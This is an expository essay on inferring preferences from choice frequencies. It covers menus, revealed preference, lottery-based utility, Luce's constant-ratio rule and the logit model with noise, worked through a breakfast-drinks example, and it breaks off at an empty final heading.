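# Inferring preferences from how often things are chosen

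## What is observed: options, menus and choice frequencies

A choice frequency is the fraction of occasions on which an agent (usually a person, but sometimes an animal or a firm) picks a particular option from those on offer. Economists use these fractions to forecast demand for cars, trains and newspapers, and psychologists use them to study taste and judgement. If people pick one option more often than another, they might want it more, and the fractions perhaps even show how much more. To judge whether these inferences are sound, one has to know exactly what a record of choices contains.

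The example used throughout is a record of what one person drinks at breakfast on 100 mornings. Each morning they can have tea, coffee or water, and they take exactly one. They take tea on 60 mornings, coffee on 30 and water on 10.

### Options and menus

An option is something the agent can pick on a given occasion, defined so that picking it rules out the others. A menu is the set of options available on that occasion. Here the menu is {tea, coffee, water} on all 100 mornings. Philosophers who study preference use a similar concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most applications assume that the things compared are mutually exclusive, meaning that none of them is compatible with another or included in it. Such a collection is usually called an "alternative set".

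Deciding what counts as one option takes some judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Which one someone prefers depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so they care about the results and not the goods. Similarly, someone may choose tea to get warm on a cold morning and for the caffeine before an exam, but the observer records "tea" both times.

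Why insist that options exclude one another? Because otherwise picking tea no longer means passing up coffee, and a count of teas stops being a comparison with anything. Suppose an observer watches two other people, who may have both drinks or none, and simply tallies each drink. Both people have tea on 70 mornings out of 100 and coffee on 50. The fractions add up to 1.2, which is already a sign of trouble, and the tallies hide the fact that the two people behave quite differently:

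| What they took | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 50 | 20 |
| Coffee only | 30 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 30 |

The first person always has at least one drink, and usually only one. The second never has coffee without tea, and on 30 mornings has neither. Treating "both" and "neither" as separate options, as the table does, fixes the problem, because every morning then falls in exactly one row and the rows add up to 100.

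Economists do the same in discrete-choice modelling, the statistical study of which one of several distinct options people pick. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* gives a typical example, in which people drive, take the subway or walk to work. Someone who drives to a station and continues by train fits two of these options. The analyst can add "car, then train" to the menu, or can ask only for the main mode of travel and leave the other leg of the trip unrecorded.

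The choice of menu can settle a question before anyone looks at the data. *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities* (Gentzkow, 2006) studied whether a newspaper's free website takes readers away from its print edition or brings it new ones. The usual models assumed that each consumer picks exactly one product. Gentzkow thought this was a fair starting point for cars, but with newspapers it rules out the possibility that the website brings print new readers, since anyone who takes up the website must by assumption drop the paper. So for two products, A and B, he let people choose A only, B only, both or neither. The four probabilities sum to one, so only three are free to vary. The number of combinations doubles with every product added, and his application had eight because it covered three products, the *Washington Post*, its website and the rival *Washington Times*.

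A menu should also be exhaustive, meaning that it covers every case. Suppose the breakfast record had run for 120 mornings and the person had nothing on 20 of them. An observer with columns only for tea, coffee and water would leave those mornings out and report tea at 60 per cent, when the person had tea on half of all mornings. Tea would still outnumber coffee two to one, but readers couldn't tell how often the person drinks anything at breakfast. Adding an option called "nothing" or "other" lets the observer count those mornings. The options can be coarse or fine, as long as every case fits exactly one of them. For the number of laptops in a household, "none, one, more than one" will do, and so will a longer list.

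Catch-all options lump unlike things together. In a study of car purchases, as Gentzkow notes, "no car" stands for each person's best alternative, which might be taking the bus, riding the subway or walking. When people can combine products, every option on the menu has this problem. Someone recorded as reading "*Post* only" may also have watched half an hour of CNN. Gentzkow imagines a case in which watching CNN makes people keener on the printed paper and less keen on the website, while the paper and the website have no effect on each other. An observer with no data on television would never see anyone read both, and would conclude that the two compete. Gentzkow considers this conclusion correct for a market with CNN, though it would be wrong for one without it. Even with a formally perfect menu, then, the observed choices may depend on alternatives that the observer did not record.

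### From frequency to probability

The choice frequency of tea is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. That is a fact about mornings that have already happened. The quantity of interest is normally the choice probability, the long-run value that the frequency estimates. The notation is P(x, A): the probability that the agent picks option x from menu A. Each such number lies between 0 and 1, and over an exhaustive menu of mutually exclusive options they add up to 1. With A = {tea, coffee, water}, the record gives these estimates:

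P(tea, A) ≈ 0.6, P(coffee, A) ≈ 0.3, P(water, A) ≈ 0.1.

The notation includes the menu because the probability of choosing tea can differ from one menu to another. P(tea, {tea, coffee}) is the probability of choosing tea on a morning when the water has run out. The 100 mornings include no observations from this menu, so inferring that probability from them requires a theory of how choices on different menus are related.

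The estimates are also less precise than they look. If the probabilities stay the same from one morning to the next and each pick is independent of the last, the usual 95 per cent margin on the figure for tea is about ten percentage points either way, so the true value could easily be 0.52 or 0.68. The ratios are even less precise. The record has two teas for every coffee, but it is compatible with a ratio anywhere from roughly 1.3 to 3.1. It has six teas for every glass of water, but the range for that ratio is about 3 to 12, because the record includes only ten glasses of water.

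Both of those assumptions can fail, too. Imagine that the person follows a ten-day rota, with tea six times, coffee three times and water once. After 100 mornings the totals are exactly 60, 30 and 10, yet nothing was left to chance on any of them, and someone who knew the rota could have predicted every cup. Totals throw away the order of the choices, and with it the evidence that would expose the rota. (Why choices vary at all, whether from noise, changing tastes or a liking for variety, is a large subject in itself.)

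### One person many times, or many people once

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory on choice probabilities in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), but admitted that they are hard to estimate for a single person. Part of the difficulty is the number of observations needed. To estimate the probability that someone chooses tea at breakfast to within one percentage point, an observer would need about 9,200 mornings, or 25 years. Few people's tastes stay the same for that long. Running the trials in a single afternoon in a laboratory doesn't help much, because people remember their recent choices and get tired of tea.

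The obvious alternative is to ask 100 people once each. If 60 choose tea, 30 coffee and 10 water, the table is the same as before, but it may describe something different. Each person may choose like the original person, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or 60 people may always choose tea, 30 always coffee and 10 always water. In the second case, 0.6 is the share of people who always choose tea, not any one person's probability of choosing it.

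Observing the same 100 people on a second morning would distinguish the two cases. If nobody wavers, all of them repeat their choice. If everybody wavers in the same way, each person has a 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 chance of having the same drink twice, so about 46 people repeat their choice. Most real populations will fall somewhere in between, with some people choosing consistently and others not.

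Gentzkow used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area, taken between March 2000 and February 2003. In the raw data, people who read the *Post* online also tended to read it in print. Reading one edition may make the other more appealing, or some people may just like news and read a lot of it. Researchers cannot separate these explanations if they count each person once, however large the sample, but they can if they observe the same people repeatedly. Someone for whom one edition makes the other more appealing will read both on some days and neither on others, whereas someone who likes news but treats the editions as interchangeable will read each often, but more likely on alternate days. With two products, one day of data gives three independent choice frequencies, and two days give fifteen, one fewer than the sixteen possible pairs of daily choices.

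The survey asked what people had read in the past 24 hours and over the past five weekdays, which gave Gentzkow a limited view of the same person over time. He combined this with facts that should affect only online reading, such as having internet access at work. A model that ignored hidden differences between people implied that the website raised the print edition's profits by $10.5 million a year. Once he allowed for those differences, he estimated that the two editions were rivals. Closing the website would have brought the printed *Post* 27,000 more readers a day, or 1.5 per cent, and the website was costing it about $5.5 million a year in lost print profits. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, including that a person's general taste for news stays constant over the week, and he grants that none of his evidence comes from an ideal natural experiment. But the reversal is hard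 to dismiss as a matter of detail. Anyone who infers individual preferences from a pooled table is assuming, usually without saying so, that the people in it are alike.

### What kind of number

Even if the 60 and the 30 come from one person and are accurate, what we can do with them depends on the kind of scale they are on. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four kinds by the operations that make sense on them. The simplest kind, like the numbers on players' shirts, only tells things apart, and the other three matter here.

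On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* includes street numbers and the hardness of minerals among Stevens's examples. Number 60 is further along the street than number 30, but it need not be twice as far from the corner, and the distance from 30 to 60 may differ from the distance from 60 to 90. Similarly, Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *On Measurement Scales* that we do not know whether the survey answer "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral".

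On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also meaningful. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the change of going from 20 to 25, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the changes are 18 and 9 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves change with the conversion. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example of a day at 90°F that follows a day at 45°F. The second day looks twice as warm in Fahrenheit but more than four times as warm in Celsius, where the readings are 32.2°C and 7.2°C. Both ratios depend on where the makers of each scale happened to put zero, so neither is a fact about the weather.

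A ratio scale has a zero that is not arbitrary, so ratios are meaningful too. For example, a 60-centimetre shelf is twice as long as a 30-centimetre one, whether they are measured in centimetres or inches.

In general, a statement about a quantity is meaningful if it stays true under every change of numbers that the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any renumbering that keeps the order. An interval scale permits multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale permits only multiplication by a positive constant.

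Counts are on a ratio scale, so 60 mornings is twice as many as 30. It is unclear whether the counts also measure something about the person and, if so, what and on which of these scales. A cautious observer might use only the order of the counts and conclude that the person ranks tea above coffee. A bolder one might also compare the gaps and infer that tea beats coffee by more than coffee beats water, because the first gap is 30 mornings and the second is 20. A still bolder one might also use the ratio and conclude that the person wants tea twice as much as coffee. A sceptic would point to the rota and accept none of these conclusions.

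## Revealed preference and utility: what choices show without frequencies

The standard economic theory of choice doesn't use data on how often each option is chosen. An economist looks at one choice from each of several menus and checks whether a single ranking of the options could explain them all. If one can, the choices reveal that ranking, and utilities are numbers that represent it.

### Samuelson's programme

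The economists of the 1870s explained purchases by the pleasure that goods give people, and they treated pleasure as an amount. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, their successors in the 1930s and 1940s gave up the amounts and kept only a ranking from better to worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that this did not go far enough. His colleagues no longer claimed to know by introspection how a person's utility behaves, but they still made assumptions about the rate at which a person would trade one good for another, and he expected many people to doubt that introspection could justify those either. Even the most modern work, he wrote, showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to begin with what people buy and to require only that their purchases be consistent with one another.

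In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) reviewed the work Samuelson did as a doctoral student and found that he advocated ordinal utility from around the middle of 1938. Moscati therefore thinks Samuelson's reputation as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility is misleading. The consistency conditions are the same on either reading of Samuelson, and whether a preference is more than a pattern of choices is a separate question.

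### From picks to a ranking

The core idea, as Hands sums it up, is that someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. The economist Amartya Sen gave the name alpha to a version that applies to menus of any kind:

*If an agent picks x from a menu, the agent also picks x from any smaller menu that contains x and otherwise only options from the first.*

The tallest person in a country is also the tallest person in their own street, and alpha applies the same logic to being the best option on a menu. (Some textbooks call it independence of irrelevant alternatives, but other writers use that name for different conditions.)

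Tea, coffee and water form four menus with more than one option: all three drinks, and the three pairs. Suppose someone takes tea when all three are available. By alpha, they must also take tea from {tea, coffee} and from {tea, water}. Alpha leaves open only the choice from {coffee, water}, which decides second place. If they take coffee, the ranking is tea, coffee, water, and they have taken the highest-ranked drink available on every menu.

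A person could make one pick from each of these four menus in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. Only six satisfy alpha, one for each order in which three drinks can stand. The other 18 go wrong in one of two ways:

- In 12 of them the pairs give a perfectly good ranking, but the pick from the full menu doesn't fit it. For example, the person takes tea over coffee, tea over water and coffee over water, and then takes coffee when all three are there.
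- In 6 of them the pairs go round in a circle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. Whatever the person takes from the full menu, they reject it in one of the pairs.

Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, makes the same division in general. He works with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which strengthens alpha to deal with ties. Under this axiom, an agent who is willing to pick x from one menu containing y must also be willing to pick x from any menu containing both where the agent is willing to pick y. The axiom guarantees that the choices between pairs form a ranking and that this ranking fits the choices from larger menus. Schenone replaces it with two axioms, one for each guarantee, so that an economist who finds a violation can tell which part has failed.

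Alpha alone doesn't guarantee a ranking once ties are possible. In one of Schenone's examples, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when Korea is paired with one of those cities. From all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea. These choices satisfy alpha but don't form a ranking, because in a ranking, two cities that both tie with Korea must also tie with each other.

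Some violations seem sensible. Schenone recalls an example from Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a diner chooses chicken when the only other option is steak tartare, but chooses steak tartare when the restaurant also has frog legs. This breaks alpha, since the diner takes steak tartare from the larger menu and turns it down on the smaller one. But frog legs are a sign of a good kitchen, where steak tartare is a better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports that some people dismiss counterexamples to alpha because they think it only covers menu changes that give the agent no new information about the options. According to the same note, it is doubtful that anyone can identify those changes without already relying on a condition like alpha. That worry seems right, because an economist who may redescribe the options after every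 violation could never find that a choice breaks alpha.

### Shopping baskets

Samuelson was mainly interested in shoppers, whose menu is every basket of goods they can afford. Suppose tea costs £1 a cup and coffee £2 in the first week, and someone buys 2 teas and 4 coffees for £10. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 teas and 2 coffees, again for £10. At the first week's prices the second basket would have cost £8, so the shopper passed it up although it was cheaper. At the second week's prices the first basket would also have cost £8. Each basket is therefore revealed to be better than the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles of any length in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought. Anyone who maximises a utility that rises with every good will satisfy it. Sydney Afriat proved the converse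 in 1967, showing that if a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some continuous and increasing utility function accounts for all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the word "increasing" is essential, because without it a person who was indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measured how hard this test is to pass by calculating how often a shopper who divided the money at random would pass it. In their illustration with two budgets, such a shopper passes about 82 per cent of the time with two goods and 95 per cent with three. They proved that, for a fixed number of observations and under mild assumptions about prices, the pass rate approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number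 of goods grows. A circle requires some basket to be weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap at another time, and most ways of dividing money among many goods are too even for that.

Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation like that in the grocery records of 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten observations, simulated shoppers who chose at random passed the test more than 90 per cent of the time once there were nine goods. Even with 50 observations, their pass rate reached 95 per cent by 20 goods. Extra assumptions can make the test harder to pass. One is that preferences within a group of goods don't depend on what the shopper buys outside it. Under that assumption, sorting 24 goods into six groups of four cuts the pass rate for ten observations from 99.96 per cent to at most 7 per cent. Without such assumptions, a consistent record of grocery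 shopping is poor evidence that the shopper was maximising anything.

### Why the numbers are only ordinal

Suppose that the picks among tea, coffee and water do pass, and the ranking is tea, coffee, water. Both of these sets of utilities fit all four picks:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second set | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the first set, coffee is nearly as good as tea and much better than water, while in the second it is much worse than tea and hardly better than water. The person has already chosen from every menu of these drinks, so more choices of the same kind could not show which set is right.

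The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for any finite set of options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Any other numbers in the same order represent the preferences equally well, which is what it means for utility to be ordinal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the argument for ordinal utility to economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, who held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility. If someone chooses tea over coffee, we have reason to say that tea has more utility for them, but it is hard to see how we could discover that it has twice as much. The ordinalists concluded that economists should stop thinking of utility as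 a quantity.

Ordinal utilities therefore can't be meaningfully averaged. Suppose a coin toss gives tea on heads and water on tails. Its average utility is 5 in both sets, compared with 9 for coffee in the first set and 1 in the second. Both sets rank the drinks in the same order, but coffee ranks above the coin toss only in the first. An observer could learn about the gaps between utilities by offering the person a choice between coffee and the coin toss.

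### Measuring gaps with lotteries

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Their 1944 version added lotteries to the available choices. A lottery is an option that can lead to different results, each with a stated probability.

Call tea A, coffee B and water C, and suppose the person prefers A to B and B to C. The observer offers a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. When p is close to 0, the lottery will almost certainly give C, so the person chooses B. When p is close to 1, the person chooses the lottery. The observer adjusts p to find the value in between at which the person is indifferent. Suppose that value is 0.7.

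The observer can now choose a zero and a unit, as the makers of a thermometer do. Let u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1. If a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, then

u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

With water at 0 and tea at 1, coffee is at 0.7, so the gap between water and coffee is 7/3 of the gap between coffee and tea. If the observer had set water at 10 and tea at 20 instead, coffee would be at 17 and the gaps would be 7 and 3, in the same proportion. This is an interval scale, like Celsius. Coffee's position on it rules out the first set of numbers in the table and also the second, which has coffee at 1 out of 10.

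Options outside the original range fit on the same scale. If the person likes hot chocolate even more than tea, the observer looks for a lottery between hot chocolate and water that the person likes exactly as much as tea. If that lottery gives a one-half chance of hot chocolate, then half the utility of hot chocolate must equal 1, so its utility is 2.

This method works only if the person's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence means that replacing one prize in a lottery with something at least as good never makes the lottery worse. Reduction means that only the final chances of each prize matter, not how many draws settle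 them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method yields utilities that represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions, and that these utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

People can violate these conditions. For example, someone violates continuity if they dread water so much that they would take coffee over any lottery with even a tiny chance of water. No value of p would make them indifferent between the lottery and the coffee, so the method can't assign the coffee a utility.

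Even when the method works, the gaps between its numbers may not measure how much more a person wants one drink than another. Someone might feel that coffee is about halfway between water and tea, but dislike gambling and therefore hold out for a 0.7 chance of tea before giving up a certain coffee. The method puts coffee at 0.7 for this person too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that reading the number as a measure of desirability presumes that people value a lottery at the average desirability of its prizes. The five conditions guarantee that some utility function makes the person look as if they do, but not that this function matches how strongly the person wants each drink.

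The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people, because the observer chose to make each person's scale run from 0 to 1. Two people might both put coffee at 0.7, even if one loves tea and hates water while the other barely cares what they drink.

### The probability inside the option

The 0.7 in this method is the chance of getting tea after the person has picked the lottery. The observer sets it as a feature of that option. It is easy to confuse with a choice frequency, since both are probabilities and both come from watching someone choose.

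A drinks machine has two buttons. One always gives coffee, and the other gives tea with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3. Someone who presses the second button on all 100 mornings gets tea about 70 times and water about 30 times. Their choice frequency for that button is 1, and the machine determines the split between tea and water. An observer who saw only the cups might conclude that the person sometimes wants water.

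The utility of 0.7 doesn't predict a choice frequency of 0.7 either. Under the standard theory, a person whose utilities are 1 for tea and 0.7 for coffee should always choose tea over coffee. If that person is indifferent between the coffee button and the lottery button, they could press each half the time or always press the coffee button out of habit. Predicting frequencies from utilities requires another assumption about how utilities lead to choices, and Luce's weights are one way to supply it.

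### What happens to the frequencies

The breakfast record is hard to fit into this framework because it has only one menu, from which the person took three different things. Economists usually handle such cases by allowing a set of acceptable options for each menu, so that someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee has both in the set. But Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) observe in *Inferential Choice Theory* that we never see that set, only a single pick on each occasion.

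They propose to infer the set from repeated picks, which requires a rule for when an option has been picked often enough to count. One rule, which a standard textbook hints at, is to count everything that the person ever picks. Balakrishnan and colleagues find this too generous, since an option with a probability of 0.001 may just be a mistake. The opposite rule is to count only the most probable option, but then one with a probability of 0.49 out of two would drop out. Between these extremes they use a threshold λ, a number between 0 and 1, and count x as acceptable on menu A if

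P(x, A) ≥ λ × (the highest choice probability on A).

If a person chooses tea with probability 0.6, coffee with 0.3 and water with 0.1, only tea is acceptable when λ is above 1/2. When λ is between 1/6 and 1/2, tea and coffee are both acceptable, and the person counts as indifferent between them. Below 1/6, all three drinks are acceptable. Balakrishnan and colleagues let the analyst choose λ, and suggest a higher value when choices are noisy, for example because people are in a hurry. For small samples they add a statistical test, which assumes that the choices are independent and that the probabilities stay the same.

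The threshold can affect whether people look consistent. Balakrishnan and colleagues applied their method to experiments in which 26 people made the same choices between pairs 20 times each. These included a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky that researchers often cite as evidence of circular preferences. With some settings, violations of the weak axiom were still significant but less pronounced than Tversky had reported.

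Whatever the threshold, most of the information in the frequencies disappears. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between x and y 100 times. Ann picks x 99 times and Ben picks it 51 times. Taking these frequencies as the probabilities, the analyst would record:

| What counts as acceptable | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anything ever picked | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Anything picked at least half as often as the favourite | Prefers x | Indifferent |
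| Only the favourite | Prefers x | Prefers x |

The first and last rules give Ann and Ben identical entries, although Ann almost never picks y and Ben picks it nearly half the time. The middle rule separates them, but it also groups someone who picks x 67 times with Ann and someone who picks it 66 times with Ben.

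## Choice probability as a measure of relative value

The difference between Ann's 99 picks of x and Ben's 51 seems to reflect how they feel about x and y, and Luce found a way to use it in *Individual Choice Behavior*. He imposed one condition on how choice probabilities change from menu to menu, and proved that each option can then be assigned a positive number, its Luce weight, so that the choice probabilities on every menu are proportional to the weights. No one has found a better basis for inferring values from choice frequencies.

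### The constant-ratio rule

Luce's condition is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. If someone takes tea twice as often as coffee when water is available, they must also take tea twice as often as coffee when the water has run out. In symbols, for any menu A that contains both x and y,

P(x, A) / P(y, A) = P(x, {x, y}) / P(y, {x, y}).

This is the constant-ratio rule, which many writers call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from Sen's alpha, which restricts which option someone picks, not how often they pick it.

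Luce stated the condition as a choice in two stages. The probability of choosing an option from a menu is the probability of first selecting some smaller menu that contains it, and then choosing the option from there (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021, *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*). In the breakfast record, the person has tea or coffee on 90 mornings out of 100. If they take tea two-thirds of the time when only those two are available, the probability of tea on the full menu should be 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the probability of coffee should be 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The 0.9 cancels when we divide one by the other, so the odds stay at two to one.

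Luce also assumed that each option in a pair has some chance, however small, since otherwise the odds would involve dividing by zero.

### From odds to weights

To derive the weights, choose any option as the unit, call it o, and give it a weight of 1. Every other option gets a weight equal to its odds against o:

w(x) = P(x, {x, o}) / P(o, {x, o}).

On the menu {x, y, o}, where x and y are two other options, the odds of x against y are the odds of x against o divided by the odds of y against o, because the probability of o cancels. By the constant-ratio rule, the odds against o are w(x) for x and w(y) for y, so the odds of x against y are w(x)/w(y). By the same rule, these odds hold on every menu that contains both x and y, with or without o.

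That leaves the probabilities themselves. Fix a menu A and an option y on it. For every option x on A,

P(x, A) = P(y, A) × w(x)/w(y).

Add up these equations over all the options on A. The left-hand sides add up to 1, because the agent always picks something. The right-hand sides add up to P(y, A) × W/w(y), where W is the sum of the weights on A. Therefore

P(y, A) = w(y)/W.

With water as the unit, the breakfast record gives tea a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and coffee a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. Those three numbers now predict choices from menus on which nobody has observed the person, in percentages:

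| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Tea and coffee | 67 | 33 | – |
| Tea and water | 86 | – | 14 |
| Coffee and water | – | 75 | 25 |

If tea had been the unit, the weights would have been 1, 1/2 and 1/6, which are the same numbers divided by 6. In general, any other set of weights, v, that gives the same choice probabilities as w is w multiplied by a single number. This is because v(x)/v(o) must equal the odds of x against o, which is w(x), so v(x) = v(o) × w(x) for every x. Conversely, multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no probability, because it multiplies both w(y) and W. The weights are therefore unique up to a common multiplier, so they form a ratio scale in Stevens's sense.

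### The case for calling the weights values

If the constant-ratio rule holds, an option has the same weight whatever the other options are. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, interpret this weight as "a measure of desirability". They base this interpretation on a precise definition, under which an agent stochastically prefers s to t if, for any set of other options, the agent is more likely to choose s when s is added to the set than to choose t when t is added instead. The person at breakfast stochastically prefers tea to coffee. Against water alone, tea gets 6/7 of the choices and coffee gets 3/4. Against options with a total weight of 100, tea gets 6/106 and coffee gets 3/103. Tea also gets a larger share than coffee against any other set of options.

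Gul and colleagues' main argument extends this to groups of options. Suppose an agent is more likely to pick from group A than from group B when each is offered separately alongside the same rivals. If changing the rivals could reverse that ordering, the ordering would hardly be a fact about A and B. Gul and colleagues prove that, when the options are varied enough, only choice probabilities that come from Luce weights avoid every such reversal. "Varied enough" means roughly that, for any group and any probability between 0 and 1, there are rivals against which the agent picks from the group with exactly that probability. They accept that this is an idealisation. Even so, anyone who wants choice probabilities to rank options and groups independently of their rivals has a strong reason to want those probabilities to come from Luce weights. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question,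 and Gul and colleagues think they often don't, mainly because of near-identical options such as buses of different colours.

The weights also reduce the number of probabilities that have to be measured. Six options form 57 menus of two or more, and describing the choices from all of them takes 129 separate probabilities. Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, pointed out that if Luce is right, five of these probabilities, from suitable pairs, are enough to predict the other 124.

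Some early evidence was encouraging. Bower cites an experiment in which rats chose sugar over wheat 55 per cent of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70 per cent of the time. With Luce weights, the odds of sugar over casein must be the product of the odds for those two pairs, 1.22 and 2.33. That gives 2.85, so the rats should have chosen sugar over casein 74 per cent of the time, and they chose it 73.8 per cent of the time. Bower also asked 170 people to choose colour schemes for cars from every possible menu of two or more of four schemes. Averaged over the six pairs of schemes, the odds were 2.15 on menus of two, 2.21 on menus of three and 2.19 on the menu of four. This is only mild support, because an average can hide pairs whose odds moved in opposite directions, and the figures pool people who may have had different favourites.

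Bower proposed an explanation for why an animal might choose like this. A rat at the fork of a T-shaped maze looks at one arm, then either approaches it or looks away and starts again. Suppose the rat approaches the left arm with probability p each time it looks there, and the right arm with probability q. If it is equally likely to look either way, it ends up in the left arm with probability p/(p + q), which is Luce's rule with p and q as the weights. The model also predicted how many times the rats would glance from side to side before moving, and the counts from two groups of 15 rats fitted it closely.

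On this account, though, a Luce weight combines how attractive a rat finds an arm with how often it looks that way. A rat that looked left twice as often as right would have twice the odds of going left as a rat that looked both ways equally often, even if p and q were the same for both rats.

### Shares without a zero

An option's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. Suppose the household starts to buy orange juice, which has a weight of 10 for the person in the example. The total weight rises from 10 to 20, and the person now takes tea on 30 mornings out of 100, down from 60. Coffee falls from 30 to 15 and water from 10 to 5. Tea still has a weight of 6, and the person still takes it twice as often as coffee, but an observer who tracked only the tea might think the person likes it less than before.

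A large share doesn't make an option good, either. Suppose a patient has to take one of three revolting medicines each morning and, over 100 mornings, picks them 60, 30 and 10 times. The weights are 6, 3 and 1, as for the drinks. If the patient could also refuse, and did so nine times out of ten, refusing would have a weight of 90 and the favourite medicine would get 6 per cent of the choices. An exhaustive menu therefore gives a more useful comparison, but it still shows only relative value. Refusing may be bad for the patient too, so its weight doesn't mark the point where good options begin.

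The weights do have a zero, which would belong to an option that the agent never picks, but such an option isn't necessarily worthless. Someone might never pick a decent cup of tea if a much better one were always next to it.

### The logit rule

Economists usually write Luce's rule in another form. They replace each weight with a utility u(x), defined as the natural logarithm of the weight, so that

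P(x, A) = e^u(x) / (the sum of e^u(y) over all options y on A).

This is the logit rule, which other fields call softmax or Boltzmann choice. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that any choice data that fit one form also fit the other. For the breakfast record, the utilities are 1.79 for tea, 1.10 for coffee and 0 for water. Multiplying all the weights by the same number adds the same amount to all the utilities, so their zero point is arbitrary.

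How much more someone seems to want one drink than another depends on whether we use weights or utilities. Tea has twice the weight of coffee, but its utility is 0.69 higher, and "twice" has no meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Even which gap is larger depends on the form. In weights, tea is 3 above coffee and coffee is 2 above water, but in utilities those gaps are 0.69 and 1.10. Choice data cannot show which form is right, because both predict the same frequencies on every menu. Concluding that the person wants tea twice as much as coffee requires assuming that the weights, and not their logarithms, measure how much the person wants each drink, and the constant-ratio rule does not support that assumption.

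### Utility and noise

A more serious difficulty appears when the rule allows for noise. People choose more erratically when they are tired or in a hurry, and to capture this, economists divide each utility by a noise level λ:

P(x, A) = e^(u(x)/λ) / (the sum of e^(u(y)/λ) over all options y on A).

Set λ to 1 for the original record. Doubling it halves every exponent, which replaces each weight with its square root. The weights of 6, 3 and 1 become 2.45, 1.73 and 1. Halving the noise squares the weights instead, to 36, 9 and 1. The utilities are the same in every row of this table, which again gives percentages:

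| Noise level | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Double | 47 | 33 | 19 |

With still more noise the shares would approach one-third each, and with hardly any the person would have tea every morning.

The formula depends only on the ratio of utility to noise. An observer who sees tea's share of choices fall from 60 per cent to 47 can't tell whether the person now cares less about the differences between the drinks or has become more careless. The same problem affects comparisons between people. Ann may pick x 99 times because she much prefers it, or because she prefers it slightly and rarely makes a mistake.

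The frequencies give some information about the utilities even if the noise is unknown. The gap between tea and coffee is 0.63 of the gap between coffee and water, and because noise divides both gaps by the same number, this proportion is the same in every row of the table. So if the logit rule is right and the noise affects all the drinks equally, the frequencies put the utilities on an interval scale, as lotteries do. But the ratio of the weights changes with the noise. For tea and coffee, it is 4 in the first row, 2 in the second and 1.4 in the third.

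Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues let the noise in a person's choices depend on how long the person has to decide. In their example, someone chooses between QR codes and receives one euro for every black square in the chosen code. With no time, the choice depends on which code catches the eye. With a few seconds, the person can check a handful of squares in each code and will sometimes pick the wrong one. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always picks the code with the most, so the choice frequencies show how the codes rank but not how much more one is worth than another. Each code is worth the same number of euros in all three cases.

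Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version of the rule also gives each option a bias, which determines the choice when there is no time to think. At breakfast, tea might have a positive bias because the tin is at the front of the cupboard. The frequencies in a single table reflect this bias as well as utility and noise. They show how an analyst who watches the same person under several time limits can test the model and estimate its parts, provided that the utilities don't change. Even then, doubling all the utilities and noise levels together would not change the choices.

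### Testing the rule

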